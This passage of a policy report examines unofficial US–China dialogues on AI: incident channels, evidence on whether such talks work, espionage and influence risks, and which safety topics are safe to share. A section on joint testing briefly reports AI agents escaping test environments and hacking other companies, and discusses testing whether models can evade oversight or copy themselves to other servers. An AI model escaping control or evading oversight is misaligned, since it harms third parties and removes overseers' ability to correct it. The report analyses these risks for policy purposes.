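The agreement left most of the work undone. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on when an incident is serious enough to notify the other. Each would also need technical staff to handle the messages. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether an "incident" would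 include a stolen model or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the line.

The unofficial work could still be useful here. The role-play in the Thailand group suggested that a government would not believe a rival who called to say that a machine had caused an attack by mistake. The caller needs evidence as well as a channel, such as records from an investigation that follows rules both sides already know. The experts have worked on a draft of such rules, but they wrote it for weapons accidents, not for a commercial agent that breaks into a website.

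The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told an American broadcaster the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He first said this covered "any military decisions" and later said that "no major military operation" should start without a human, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The second version would allow smaller operations to start without one.

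VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that neither version appeared in a written statement. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) says Xi called for AI to remain under human control but does not mention military decisions. Trump also announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI, but did not explain what they would be. If Bessent is right, the two leaders have extended the Lima principle from nuclear weapons to military operations in general. But this understanding depends on one official's memory of a private conversation, whereas Lima produced a public text.

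Officials scheduled the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November. Bessent had said that he expected the two sides to compare their methods of testing advanced models before release. It is unconfirmed whether the meeting took place, and therefore whether they kept the September promise. The presidents discussed AI on 19 November, but did not have the technical discussion that Bessent had described.

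### Why sceptics expect little

China has a record of not using existing channels. Its military refused a call from the US defence secretary during the 2023 balloon crisis. That November, American and Chinese officials discussed nuclear arms control. China did not continue those talks because it objected to American arms transfers to Taiwan, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The official AI talks in Geneva do not seem to have become a regular channel either, since Chinese officials called the September 2026 meeting the first AI dialogue within the trade talks.

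An AI incident channel could fail in the same way. Beijing may see silence as a way to show displeasure, or its officials may be unable to answer until their leaders have decided what to say. Technical experts cannot solve either problem. Triolo thinks the channel could be useful even when relations are tense, but that its survival will depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

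Broader promises have had just as little substance. In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, also pledged a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they listed no steps towards limiting their arsenals and set no timetable. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

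Armed forces also have a reason to resist human control in practice. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before an enemy does. He expects commanders under pressure to rely on AI recommendations if there are no clear limits. Liao also complained that there are too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. The Brookings and Thailand groups had been playing through such scenarios for years. They met in private, which helped members speak frankly but may also have kept the lessons from other experts who could have used them.

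Proposals to restrain AI development itself face stronger objections in China. In September 2026 American companies called for a global agreement to slow work on the most advanced systems, and the idea was poorly received in China, according to KPBS. Shanahan says China sees itself as the underdog in AI. The United States was also restricting China's access to advanced chips at the time, and tightened the rules again three days before the Shenzhen summit. Beijing could see a slowdown as another way to keep China behind.

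Chris McGuire, a former official on the National Security Council, points out that China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. He suspects the September agreement was already near the limit of what the relationship allows. Kyle Chan of Brookings also thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Human control of nuclear weapons was easier to agree on because it did not require China to stop trying to catch up or the United States to give up its lead.

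## What do studies of effectiveness find?

Researchers have studied unofficial talks in civil wars and in the Middle East, South Asia and the Asia-Pacific. They mostly agree that the talks change how some participants think. There is less evidence that participants' ideas reach official discussions, and only weak evidence that governments then act differently. Almost none of this research concerns AI.

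### Why effects are hard to measure

Dialogues between nuclear-armed rivals are rare, and each pair of countries is different, so researchers cannot average over hundreds of similar cases as they would in a drug trial. Any agreement also has several possible causes. For example, when the superpowers limited missile defences, high costs and the scientists' arguments were both reasons for a treaty.

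Much of the evidence is secret. Participants rarely publish what they said, and officials seldom record where they got an idea. Researchers therefore depend on interviews with people who have spent years on a dialogue and may want funding for another. Founders Pledge, itself a funder, concedes that self-promotion makes some of the best-known success stories hard to evaluate. AI dialogues have the same problem. Shanahan, Kahl and Forrest, who linked the Lima statement to unofficial talks, had all taken part in such talks or funded them.

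Rivals are more willing to hold talks when relations are improving, and better relations also make agreements more likely. Talks and agreements would therefore often occur together even if the talks had no effect.

Other kinds of selection make talks look worse than they are. According to *Democratic Third Parties, Conflict Intensity, and International Mediation* (2021), difficult conflicts attract more mediators, although democracies tend to mediate easier ones because voters may punish leaders for failing. A speaker quoted in a paper from UCDP, a Swedish programme that collects data on armed conflict, compared mediators to hospitals, which are not worse at curing people than student health centres just because more of their patients die.

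Some researchers study only successes. *Assessing the Contingency Model of Third-Party Intervention in Successful Cases of Prenegotiation* (2007) compares five cases in which the work done before formal negotiations succeeded. Such a comparison can show how success came about, but not which features caused it, because failed dialogues may have had the same features.

Allen, Badr and colleagues (2013) interviewed 80 organisers and participants for *Bridging Divides*, a Princeton policy workshop report. They argue that the many practitioners who conclude that their work cannot be measured do the field a disservice. They found few attempts by independent outsiders to measure what Track 2 achieves, and Kaye told them that the lack of systematic evaluation hurts its credibility. But they also wrote that a substantial amount of evidence suggests Track 2 can be quite effective, which is hard to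 reconcile with so few independent evaluations.

### Three kinds of effect

People who call a dialogue effective may mean very different things:

| Effect on | What researchers look for | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Changes in their beliefs, trust or behaviour | Whether the changes last, and whether these people influence anyone |
| Policy debate | The dialogue's ideas or terms in official papers, negotiations or the press | Whether leaders act on them |
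| Policy | A decision that would otherwise have been different | How much of the difference the dialogue made |

Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. At talks in Stockholm in 1995, Israelis and Palestinians worked closely with senior officials on each side and reached an understanding of what a final settlement would involve. According to Allen and colleagues, no formal negotiations followed.

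### Comparing dialogues in Asia and the Middle East

In her 2007 study, Kaye looked for all three kinds of effect: whether regional dialogues on arms control had led participants to think about security more cooperatively, whether the wider society had noticed their ideas, and whether official policy had changed. She found the South Asian dialogues, on Kashmir and other issues, somewhat more effective than those in the Middle East. One reason was that official Arab–Israeli peace talks had made little progress, which held back the unofficial dialogues.

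Kaye's comparison of two regions is more informative than a single success story because it includes disappointing cases. But the regions differ in many ways, including how many states were involved and whether they recognised one another, so we can't tell from two cases which difference mattered. If unofficial talks do better where official ones are advancing, some of their apparent success is due to better relations. She thought the main result was a large network of influential people who were more open to cooperation, which is an effect on participants.

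Simon (2001), in *Evaluating Track II Approaches to Security Diplomacy in the Asia Pacific*, studied experts who had an official audience from the start. The national Councils on Security Cooperation in the Asia-Pacific prepare studies and recommendations for the ASEAN Regional Forum, where governments from Southeast Asia and beyond discuss security. Simon used the councils to test the theory of epistemic communities, which predicts that experts can influence governments by working on problems that officials consider premature, too sensitive or too time-consuming.

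He found some support for the theory. The councils came up with new ideas, gave early warnings and helped to build consensus. The forum adopted their definition of preventive diplomacy and took up several of their agreements on managing the oceans. The councils also set up a database on nuclear energy safety. These results are easier to trace than most because the experts wrote their proposals down and sent them to a known recipient. However, governments can adopt a definition without changing how they act.

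Simon also found that the theory needed changing. The line between officials and outsiders was blurred, and national differences often overrode scholarly objectivity. Experts also tended to keep to ideas they thought governments would accept. This tendency makes the councils' successes harder to interpret, because a group that proposes only what governments already like will see many of its proposals adopted even if it has little influence on what governments do.

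### What does "1.2 times as effective" mean?

*The effectiveness of tracks of diplomacy strategies in third-party interventions* (Böhmelt, 2010), a statistical study of mediation, contains the best-known quantitative findings in this field. In mediation, a third party helps the sides in a conflict reach an agreement. Böhmelt found that official mediators tend to be the most effective, because they have more leverage and resources, and that official and unofficial efforts together can achieve more than either alone.

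Founders Pledge cites Böhmelt's study as suggesting that several tracks together are 1.2 times as effective as official diplomacy alone. But the study's abstract gives no such figure, and Founders Pledge does not explain what the 1.2 multiplies. With a hypothetical 40% success rate for official mediation alone, adding unofficial efforts would raise the rate to 48% if 1.2 multiplies the probability of success, but only to about 44% if it multiplies the odds, which many statistical models use. If the study scored outcomes on a scale, such as from no result to a full settlement, the figure might not translate into a success rate. It is therefore unsuitable for forecasting the success of an AI dialogue.

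The direction of the result is more useful than the number, because Böhmelt accounted for mediated conflicts not being a random sample. He used a Heckman selection model, which first estimates what makes a conflict likely to attract mediation and then what makes mediation succeed, allowing for unmeasured factors that affect both.

This method can correct for differences between conflicts with and without mediation, but not necessarily for differences between mediated conflicts with one track and those with several. Founders Pledge points out that parties who badly want a settlement may invite more tracks, and that unofficial organisers may choose disputes where they expect to succeed, so it treats the result as weak evidence.

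Another limitation of the data is that many cases come from the same conflicts. Allen and colleagues report that the data include 345 instances of Track 2 in 70 conflicts, or about five per conflict. Efforts in the same conflict share its history and leaders, so researchers can learn less from them than from 345 unrelated cases.

*Disaggregating Mediations*, an article in the *British Journal of Political Science*, argues that larger groups of mediators are more effective only up to a point, and that mediators who distrust one another do worse. Even sound findings about mediation might not apply to AI, because the American and Chinese experts who discuss military AI usually have no mediator and are trying to prevent a future accident rather than end a war.

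### Contact between groups

Many organisers and funders rely on intergroup contact theory, which predicts that people become less prejudiced against another group when they spend time with its members. Much of the early research concerned racial prejudice. For example, researchers assigned Black and white students to share dormitory rooms and surveyed changes in their attitudes. In 2016 the economists Marianne Bertrand and Esther Duflo reviewed the experimental evidence and concluded that contact reduces prejudice, but that it was still unclear under what conditions it works best.

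Founders Pledge reports that a 2006 meta-analysis found a mean correlation of −0.215 between contact and prejudice. People who had more contact with another group tended to be less prejudiced, but differences in contact accounted for less than 5% of the variation in prejudice (0.215 squared is about 0.046).

With a correlation of this size, if both measures follow a bell curve, about 43% of the half of people with more contact would show above-average prejudice, compared with 57% of the half with less. The relationship is real but modest, and some of it may arise because tolerant people seek more contact, but studies with better measures tended to find larger effects.

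It is doubtful whether this finding applies to rival states. *Track 2 Dialogues* (Fisher, Tadevosyan and Cuhadar, 2023), a review for USIP, lists the conditions in which contact works best: a friendly setting, equal status, a shared task, mutual dependence and support from the participants' institutions. A good organiser can provide the friendly setting and the shared task, but not the support of two governments that see each other as threats.

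Prejudice may also have little to do with the dispute. An American planner who likes and respects her Chinese colleagues may still want better military AI than China's, because the two countries' interests conflict over Taiwan. Even if contact changes the views of 20 experts, they still have to persuade officials who never met the other side. Founders Pledge leaves contact theory out of its case for funding dialogues, for similar reasons and because it distrusts many published findings in social psychology.

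### What dialogue evaluations test

Fisher and colleagues reviewed qualitative and quantitative research on dialogue, concentrating on long-running conflicts over identity. Most of these are between groups within a country, though the conflict between India and Pakistan also counts. The reviewers are not neutral, since USIP has funded more than 100 dialogue projects and Fisher helped develop one of the main methods. But they describe some of the evidence as dubious.

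Most of the dialogues reviewed seem to have changed participants for the better. Empathy and trust usually increased in dialogues that aimed to build relationships. However, more studies measured changes in what people thought than in how they felt or behaved. Few used randomised experiments, in which researchers choose participants by lot so that those who attend are not simply people who were already open to compromise.

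A study's result can depend on what it measures. Alexandra Scacco and Shana Warren studied a grassroots programme that brought together members of religious groups in conflict. The programme had little effect on prejudice but reduced discriminatory behaviour in mixed classrooms, which an evaluation of attitudes alone would have missed. Similarly, an evaluation that tests only whether military experts feel friendlier towards each other could miss a change in the advice they give.

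The evidence on whether such changes last is contradictory. Some studies found that the changes reversed after participants went home, especially if the conflict continued. A survey on the last day of a conference is therefore weak evidence of what a participant will tell the foreign ministry six months later. Researchers also know little about how dialogue creates trust, or whether trust does more than empathy to bring about wider political change.

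Evidence about effects on policy comes mainly from single case studies, with some comparisons. One of the best designs is Cuhadar's comparison of four Israeli–Palestinian dialogues. Because the conflict and the type of dialogue were the same, neither could explain why some ideas reached negotiators and others did not. She found that transfer was less likely to succeed if the ideas reached only one side, however close the participants were to their leaders, or if the leaders would not push for them. The United States and other mediators were important in carrying ideas from the workshops into official talks. American and Chinese experts on AI have no obvious equivalent mediator, so more depends on each team's own contacts.

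Close contact with leaders gives participants influence and privileged information but makes critical thinking harder, a problem Herman Kraft called the autonomy dilemma. This may be why Simon's experts avoided ideas that governments would dislike. David Capie found that in Southeast Asia transfer was most likely in times of change, when leaders were looking for new ideas. An evaluator who reports a year after a meeting could therefore dismiss a proposal that officials will want five years later.

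### Do rare successes justify many failures?

Founders Pledge considers dialogues worth funding even if most of them fail. It reasons that governments spend far more on defence and foreign policy than donors do, so a dialogue that slightly improves a few major decisions could bring benefits that far exceed its cost.

Suppose a series of meetings costs $2 million and a major success, such as preventing a war, would be worth $1 billion. The series is then worth funding if its chance of causing that success is above 0.2%, since 0.2% of $1 billion is $2 million.

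It is hard to know whether the chance is above 0.2%. Suppose a funder examined 20 comparable series and found that one had preceded a major success. The observed rate is 5%, but with so few cases a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 25%. If there is an even chance that the success would have happened anyway, the funder should halve both figures, to about 0.06% and 12%. The series would not be worth its cost if the chance were 0.06%, but it would be worth many times its cost if the chance were 12%.

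Real funders know even less, because nobody has a full list of attempts. Someone who has heard only about one success cannot tell whether it came from 20 attempts or 2,000, so funders cannot use the Pugwash case to estimate how often dialogues succeed.

The calculation also depends on the value a funder puts on success. If preventing a war is worth $100 billion, the required probability falls to 0.002%, which no feasible study could rule out. A funder could use the same reasoning to support almost any project connected with nuclear war. The calculation also assumes that a failed dialogue costs only its budget, although some may do harm. It assumes that an extra dialogue adds as much as the first, but a tenth US–China dialogue on AI might well reach the same officials as the previous nine. Founders Pledge lists the right number of dialogues among its open questions.

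The argument can justify a modest bet by a donor who could afford to lose the money, but the donor would still have reason to ask for evidence, since that is how they would discover that the bet was bad.

### A feasible evaluation

Allen and colleagues want funders to require independent evaluators and to set aside a fixed share of each budget to pay for them. For a $200,000 session, a 10% share would be $20,000.

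Allen and colleagues suggest asking participants about their views before, during and after the talks. Evaluators could ask participants, for example, how likely it is that the other country would let software authorise a nuclear launch, and how confident they are in their answer. Repeating the questions a year later would show whether any change had lasted. People who were invited but could not attend should answer too, for comparison, because news events also change people's views. Participants from China may not feel free to answer honestly, even anonymously, so evaluators would need to interpret their answers cautiously.

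Organisers would also register their proposals in advance, for example by depositing a dated text and a note of each government's existing policy with a trusted third party, which would keep them sealed for five years. Nobody could then claim that whatever the governments agreed had been the dialogue's aim, and unsuccessful proposals would remain on the record. The texts should be specific. Human control over nuclear weapons was already American policy before the Lima statement, so finding it in a registered text would be little evidence that the dialogue had influenced Washington. A proposal that named which office should call which counterpart within how many hours would be much easier to recognise in a later agreement.

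The third part is to trace each proposal through briefing notes, drafts and interviews with officials in both countries. Allen and colleagues did a simple version of this for Iran, comparing published proposals from people involved in US–Iranian dialogues with the interim nuclear agreement of November 2013. One proposal would have capped uranium enrichment at 3.5% to 5%, and in the agreement Iran agreed to stop enriching above 5%. Several dialogue participants, including the Iranian foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, had also joined the official teams.

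This is good evidence that people and ideas moved in the right direction. But any negotiator trying to keep Iran away from weapons-grade uranium would have thought of a cap, even without the dialogue. Evaluators would need intermediate documents, such as a memo that credits the dialogue or a draft that copies its unusual wording. Official papers may remain secret for decades, and Chinese ones for longer, so evaluators would have to fill some of the gap by interviewing officials who took no part in the dialogue.

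The last part is a comparison with similar issues that had no dialogue. Organisers usually have more topics than time, so they could list 20 suitable issues and draw lots for which ten to discuss first. Three years later, people who did not know the result of the draw would count how many issues in each group had led to official action.

Suppose officials later acted on four of the ten issues discussed and two of the ten not discussed. If the dialogue had no effect, the random choice of which issues to discuss would still produce a lead at least that large about 31% of the time. With six against one, the figure would be about 3%. One dialogue could therefore detect a large effect but would probably miss a small one, so several organisers would have to pool their results. They would also have to choose issues that are reasonably separate, because a conversation about hotlines could easily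 lead officials to act on incident reports as well.

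## What can go wrong, and how do organisers guard against it?

A bad dialogue can do harm as well as waste money. Participants may give away secrets, believe falsehoods, repeat a foreign government's propaganda or confuse their own country's negotiators. Organisers have safeguards against all of these risks, but most of the safeguards make the talks less frank, less independent or more expensive.

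### Intelligence gathering

One person told Founders Pledge that some dialogues are "stacked with collectors" from China's Ministry of State Security and other agencies. Collectors can learn useful things without hearing any secrets. For example, they might notice that an engineer is unhappy with her employer, and their agency could approach her later.

Organisers can't solve this by forbidding participants to report to their governments. Unofficial talks affect policy only if someone tells officials what happened, and a report that conveys a reassurance to Beijing may also describe the person who gave it. Only honest participants would obey a ban. Founders Pledge instead advises organisers to warn participants beforehand that their counterparts may have more than one role and may pass on everything they hear. This warning may make participants stick to official positions if they expect an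 intelligence service to read their words, especially if their government punishes dissent.

Organisers prefer to meet in person partly because video calls are easier to intercept. But when participants travel, someone could copy the data on their laptops in a hotel room. Guest and Williams (2024) do not analyse this kind of espionage in *Topics for track IIs*, a brief for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, but say they would welcome a study of it.

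### False and exaggerated claims

A delegate who hints at a powerful secret AI project may be telling the truth, boasting or following orders, and nobody at the meeting can easily check which. Guest and Williams suspect that security agencies without good information tend to assume the worst about a rival, so one boast could speed up the competition that the dialogue was meant to slow down.

False information can also hurt the side that spreads it. In 1967 Soviet disinformation to Egypt hastened the Six-Day War, which weakened Moscow's partners in the region, according to War on the Rocks' *Russian Active Measures in Germany and the United States* (2017). That disinformation did not come through an unofficial dialogue, but a false claim about military AI that did could be just as hard to control once several governments had acted on it.

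After a session, organisers can go through the discussion with their own side and pick out doubtful claims, a practice called "hotwashing". They can also ask for evidence, tell officials which claims came without any, and compare notes with organisers of other dialogues. But a request for evidence may sound like an accusation or pressure someone to reveal a secret, and organisers who compare notes may break promises of confidentiality.

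Warning participants about exaggerated claims in advance may work better than correcting the claims afterwards. In the 1980s the Reagan administration taught foreign journalists and politicians to recognise Soviet forgeries, and journalists began asking American embassies whether suspicious documents were genuine. War on the Rocks reports that a forgery was harder to refute once it was in circulation. A delegate's exaggeration differs from a forgery, but participants who know which exaggerations to expect are less likely to repeat them as fact when they return home.

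### State-run influence operations

The Soviet Union ran organisations that posed as independent peace groups but answered to Moscow. In 1982 the American affiliate of one of them, the World Peace Council, helped plan large protests around a United Nations session on disarmament. According to War on the Rocks, the affiliate persuaded the organising committee to direct the protests at American and NATO missiles and leave out Soviet ones.

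East Germany's foreign intelligence service sometimes wrote speeches for William Borm, a member of the West German parliament. Its former chief, Markus Wolf, described how it and its Soviet counterpart helped finance Generals for Peace, a group of retired generals and admirals from NATO countries, according to The New York Review of Books. Because Wolf ran the East German service, his admission is strong evidence that the services paid the money, but it does not show that the officers changed their opinions to get it.

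It is harder to establish what such operations achieved. Soviet propaganda against the neutron bomb, which the United States planned to base in West Germany, made it more difficult for Chancellor Helmut Schmidt to support the weapon in public. Robert Gates, then on the staff of the National Security Council, said the propaganda contributed to President Carter's decision to freeze production. But the KGB did not create the opposition to nuclear weapons, and War on the Rocks concludes that its campaigns mattered mainly when they could exploit an issue that already divided the public.

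In the 1980s, West German and American security agencies reported that Soviet-linked groups were successfully steering local peace campaigns. Nehring and Ziemann (2012) argue in *Do all paths lead to Moscow?* that West German activists were debating what peace, security and democracy meant, and did not merely represent Communist interests. The two accounts can both be true, because secret funding can explain why some groups had money and some slogans spread, but not why so many people who received no money agreed with them.

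Pugwash's founders knew the danger of Communist influence, and Bertrand Russell insisted on keeping the conferences separate from the World Federation of Scientific Workers, a Communist-led body that opposed American nuclear weapons but not Soviet ones. However, the federation's president, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, had worked closely with Russell on the Russell–Einstein Manifesto and helped to organise the first conference. Suspicion of Pugwash lasted for decades, and a Reagan administration official called its leaders "an unwitting tool of the Kremlin, if not worse". Kraft and colleagues find that the Eastern bloc's attempts to influence arms control debates are well documented, but that their effect on policy is far from clear.

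State control was more obvious among the Eastern participants. According to H-Diplo, Soviet and Communist Party control in Czechoslovakia ruled out independent participation. Western scientists who understood this could still learn what the government wanted them to hear, so this control did less harm than a hidden sponsor would have done.

As a safeguard, organisers usually investigate donors and refuse money that would compromise the talks. Pugwash did so when it broke with Cyrus Eaton, which freed it from his politics. Eaton had paid for three of its first five conferences, and Pugwash then had to manage on what its secretary general called a "shoestring" budget. The national academies that paid in the 1960s brought some stability, but in several countries they also linked the scientists to their government, and Pugwash became more dependent on the politics of its hosts.

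Retired officers remain a target for foreign influence. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Toy Soldiers*, prepared in early 2024, describes former senior officers and intelligence chiefs from European Union countries who promote Russian positions. The foundation has close ties to Germany's Christian Democrats, and the study is openly hostile to Moscow, so its individual accusations need independent confirmation. But AI dialogues recruit the same sort of people for their access to governments. Organisers who investigate their donors should therefore also ask retired officials who else pays them, even if some good candidates are offended and decline.

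### Undercutting official diplomacy

Suppose American negotiators ask China to allow inspections of its data centres. At a private dinner, a retired American official says that Washington would settle for a written declaration. If the Chinese side believes her, it has a strong reason to wait for that offer, and she has weakened her government's position even if she was wrong.

Unofficial talks can also substitute for official ones. China took part in the US–China nuclear dialogue for 15 years while avoiding regular official talks on the subject, and American participants generally shared more than Chinese participants. The arrangement may have suited China so well that it did not want official talks.

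In the United States, the Logan Act of 1799 makes it a crime for private citizens to conduct certain negotiations with foreign governments without authorisation. The two known indictments under it, in 1803 and 1852, led to no convictions, and an exchange of views between academics is very different from a negotiation. The law causes the most difficulty after an election, when officials of the defeated party may keep talking to a rival country, hoping that a later president will take up their work. Supporters value this continuity, but the new administration could see the talks as a competing foreign policy.

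Founders Pledge advises organisers to make clear that they don't speak on anyone's behalf and to keep their home governments informed. The American team in the Thailand dialogue on military AI did this when it met Pentagon officials before leaving. Organisers lose some independence this way, because a government that hears about an agenda in advance can object to it. If they give way to every objection, they can't maintain contacts under an administration that opposes them.

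### Choosing what to discuss

Talks about AI safety can help a rival build better AI, which Guest and Williams call "proliferation". They distinguish it from "unintended capabilities disclosure", in which participants reveal, against their government's wishes, how advanced their country's systems are.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback shows why a safety method can also make a system more capable in practice. People compare pairs of answers from a model and choose the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and its scores guide further training of the first. The first model learns to give the kind of answer the raters prefer, whether that is a refusal to help with a crime or working code for breaking into a network, so the method is as useful to an army as to a safety team. Researchers published the basic technique in 2017, so a dialogue could give away only unpublished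 refinements.

Some safety research also improves performance directly. Work on understanding what happens inside models, for example, seems to have helped developers build models that can handle longer texts. Guest and Williams therefore recommend subjects that need no unpublished technical details and methods that do little for performance:

| Subject | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Company practices | Lessons from using outside testers and assessing risks before release | Details of an audit that reveal a model's design or training data |
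| National rules | Whether one AI regulator works better than several | Which dangers are most urgent, if the answer draws on unreleased models |
| International rules | Red lines, and new institutions to oversee AI | Unpublished evidence about which dangerous abilities will appear next |
| Keeping dangerous AI from others | When researchers should withhold results | How companies protect the files that contain their trained models |
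| Safety methods | Detecting unusual behaviour; preventing failures when several AI systems interact; stopping systems from seeking power | Better ways to use human feedback in training |
| Testing | Whether a model could evade human oversight | Whether a model could help build a weapon |

Joint evaluation is delicate because a rival who learns how to run a weapons test also learns how to get weapons advice from a model, and the advice on testing reflects this. Guest and Williams think a rival would have less use for a system that escapes its own operators. This distinction was more convincing in 2024 than it is now. A model may have to break into someone else's server before it can copy itself there, and by the summer of 2026 AI agents had left their test environments and hacked other companies. Any military hacker would want to know how to bring out that skill. Guest and Williams also warned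 that research on testing autonomy could help developers build better AI agents.

The two countries also disagree about what counts as misuse. China requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", so an American who shares a better filter for harmful requests might also improve Chinese censorship.

Discussing even a safe topic can reveal confidential information. If a researcher mentions that her company has started testing whether its models can help with biological weapons, listeners may conclude that its next model has some ability in that area. Refusing to answer a question can be just as revealing if she has already answered nine similar ones. The US Navy's policy of never saying which ships carried nuclear weapons protected its secrets because it covered every ship. Experts could similarly agree beforehand not to discuss any unreleased model, although Guest and Williams accept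 that discussions might be more productive if participants could describe the problems they have seen in such models.

It is less clear whether disclosure makes a race to develop AI more dangerous. In one formal model that Guest and Williams cite, it does. In a later model, it does so only when a small lead greatly improves a competitor's chance of winning. Both models depend on strong assumptions about how developers behave, so national security is a firmer reason for caution.

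A topic also has to be worth discussing. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, asked two groups to rate 12 possible subjects for official US–China talks on AI safety, and published the results in the newsletter *ChinaTalk* in September 2026. One group had taken part in official talks under Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden, and the other was working in unofficial dialogues. The danger that AI could help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons was among the subjects that scored best for value and feasibility combined.

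Technical detail on that subject is also the riskiest to share, according to Guest and Williams. Experts can partly avoid this conflict by discussing controls, such as who may use a biological design tool, without explaining how to get dangerous answers out of it. But they would then have to take each other's word for how serious the danger is.

### Who attends, and what they publish

Kimmel's two groups differed sharply on what governments could achieve. The former negotiators saw a better than even chance of productive talks on only two subjects, nuclear risk and using AI to repair flaws in open-source software. The people from unofficial dialogues were more optimistic about almost everything. They may know more about the technology, but optimists are also more likely to join such dialogues. Scientists meeting alone could easily agree on a plan that no government would carry out, though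 disappointed negotiators might never propose any plan.

Researchers at RAND recommend inviting people of equal rank from each side, which avoids insult and gives both teams similar access to officials at home. However, rank usually comes with age, and the person who best understands a new model may be a junior engineer. Organisers could match only the heads of delegation by rank and choose everyone else for what they know.

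Regular participants learn to trust each other, but they may come to mistake agreement among themselves for agreement between their countries. Pugwash's organising committee gave Joseph Rotblat a permanent seat and rotated the others, which preserved some experience while bringing in new people. Founders Pledge sees a slight liberal bias in some dialogues and suggests inviting more conservatives, so that the work can survive a change of government in Washington. This may make it harder for the American team to agree.

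Confidential talks let people change their minds without embarrassment. The Americans who described the Thailand dialogue to DefenseScoop asked it to publish nothing until the meeting was over. Public statements put more pressure on governments and let outsiders judge the work, but they can damage the organisation that issues them. Kraft (2020), in *Confronting the German Problem*, traces Pugwash's quarrels over its criticism of the Western alliance to statements from its 1963 and 1964 conferences. Organisers can compromise by publishing definitions and technical findings while keeping the discussion private, as the Brookings–Tsinghua group did with its glossary.

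Organisers also need to plan how they will brief governments afterwards. Founders Pledge tells funders to ask for such a plan, which might include private briefings or trips to Washington. If each team briefs only its own government, the two governments may get conflicting accounts of the meeting. A short joint note on what the participants did and did not agree on would help, though they might spend the last day arguing over its wording.

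### Where to meet, and who pays

Politics can stop people from meeting, and visa problems and sanctions have already disrupted the US–China dialogues. Americans could still travel to China in the summer of 2026, when several unofficial meetings took place there. But the US export controls that limit how companies test their models for weapons knowledge also limit what Americans can say there.

Experts disagree about whether to discuss export controls on chips. Kimmel would leave them to economic officials, and Guest and Williams are unsure whether discussing them in unofficial talks would be productive. Leaving them out makes it easier to concentrate on shared dangers. But China has often criticised the controls, and Chinese experts may find it hard to take seriously a discussion of cooperation that excludes them.

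Holding a meeting in a neutral country can reduce visa problems and keep either side from controlling it, but the host country may have its own aims. Austrian money largely paid for two early Pugwash conferences held in Austria, and Kraft and colleagues link this support to the government's wish to make the country a centre of nuclear diplomacy. Participants also find it harder to see senior officials when they meet in a neutral country. The scientists who met in Beijing in 2024, by contrast, could present their red lines to Chinese officials the next day.

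Founders Pledge estimates that a session costs between $100,000 and $300,000, mainly for about a week of hotel and conference rooms and for briefings before and afterwards. It funds such talks, so it has seen real bills, but it also has an interest in making the costs look reasonable. It suggests that business-class flights, good hotels and subsidised drinks may be worth the money because they attract senior people and encourage frank conversation. The evidence for this comes largely from organisers and participants, who benefit from the spending. Pugwash became the most celebrated of these dialogues while saving on travel by meeting just before or after large scientific conferences in the same place.

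The source of the money can matter more than the amount. Chinese officials may suspect an influence operation if an American security donor pays for a meeting where they are told to worry about AI. Founders Pledge recommends donors from countries with no stake in the dispute, or several donors together. Neutral donors are hard to find when the dispute is between the world's two largest economies, and donors who fund a meeting together may each set their own conditions.

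### A crowded field with few donors

Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, counts 12 unofficial AI dialogues between China and the West, according to Kimmel. If each met twice a year at the cost Founders Pledge estimates, together they would cost between $2.4 million and $7.2 million a year. That is a large sum for the few foundations that support this work, though very small for governments.

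Founders Pledge alone has made or advised on grants to US–China dialogues run by Carnegie China, Brookings, the Pacific Forum and INHR, which works with a Chinese arms control association. It has also supported larger projects at RAND and the Carnegie Endowment that include talks with Chinese and Russian experts, and it recommends funding the organisation behind the International Dialogues on AI Safety. If such a donor changed its priorities, several channels could close at once. The nuclear dialogue closed quickly when the Pentagon withdrew its money in 2019.

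The same people and institutions also have several roles. Tsinghua's security centre hosts dialogues with both Americans and Europeans. Founders Pledge thanks Oliver Guest and Rani Martin, who re-examined the Pugwash record, for help with its report. Guest and Williams thank Saad Siddiqui, a co-author of the study on where rivals can safely cooperate. When Founders Pledge argues that contact with officials makes dialogues useful, it quotes, among others, a participant in a dialogue it had funded. None of this is improper in a small field, but when several reports agree, they may reflect the views of one circle of colleagues more than independent judgements.

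Some duplication between dialogues is useful. If one collapses, another may survive, and organisers can check a surprising claim against what Chinese experts said elsewhere. Such checks work only if organisers talk to each other, and Founders Pledge describes coordination between dialogues as ad hoc and very limited. Without coordination, a government could give different groups different messages and see which one reached Washington. Busy officials may also stop reading if they receive several memos on the same subject.

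A shared calendar listing topics would be cheap and would reveal little. Sharing notes would help more, but it would require participants' consent, and a central archive would be an obvious target for intelligence services. Kimmel suggests that the US government also invite public comments on what official AI talks should cover, as it did for a US–China trade board after the two presidents met in May 2026. Experts could then reach officials without being invited to a dialogue, although they could not include anything confidential.
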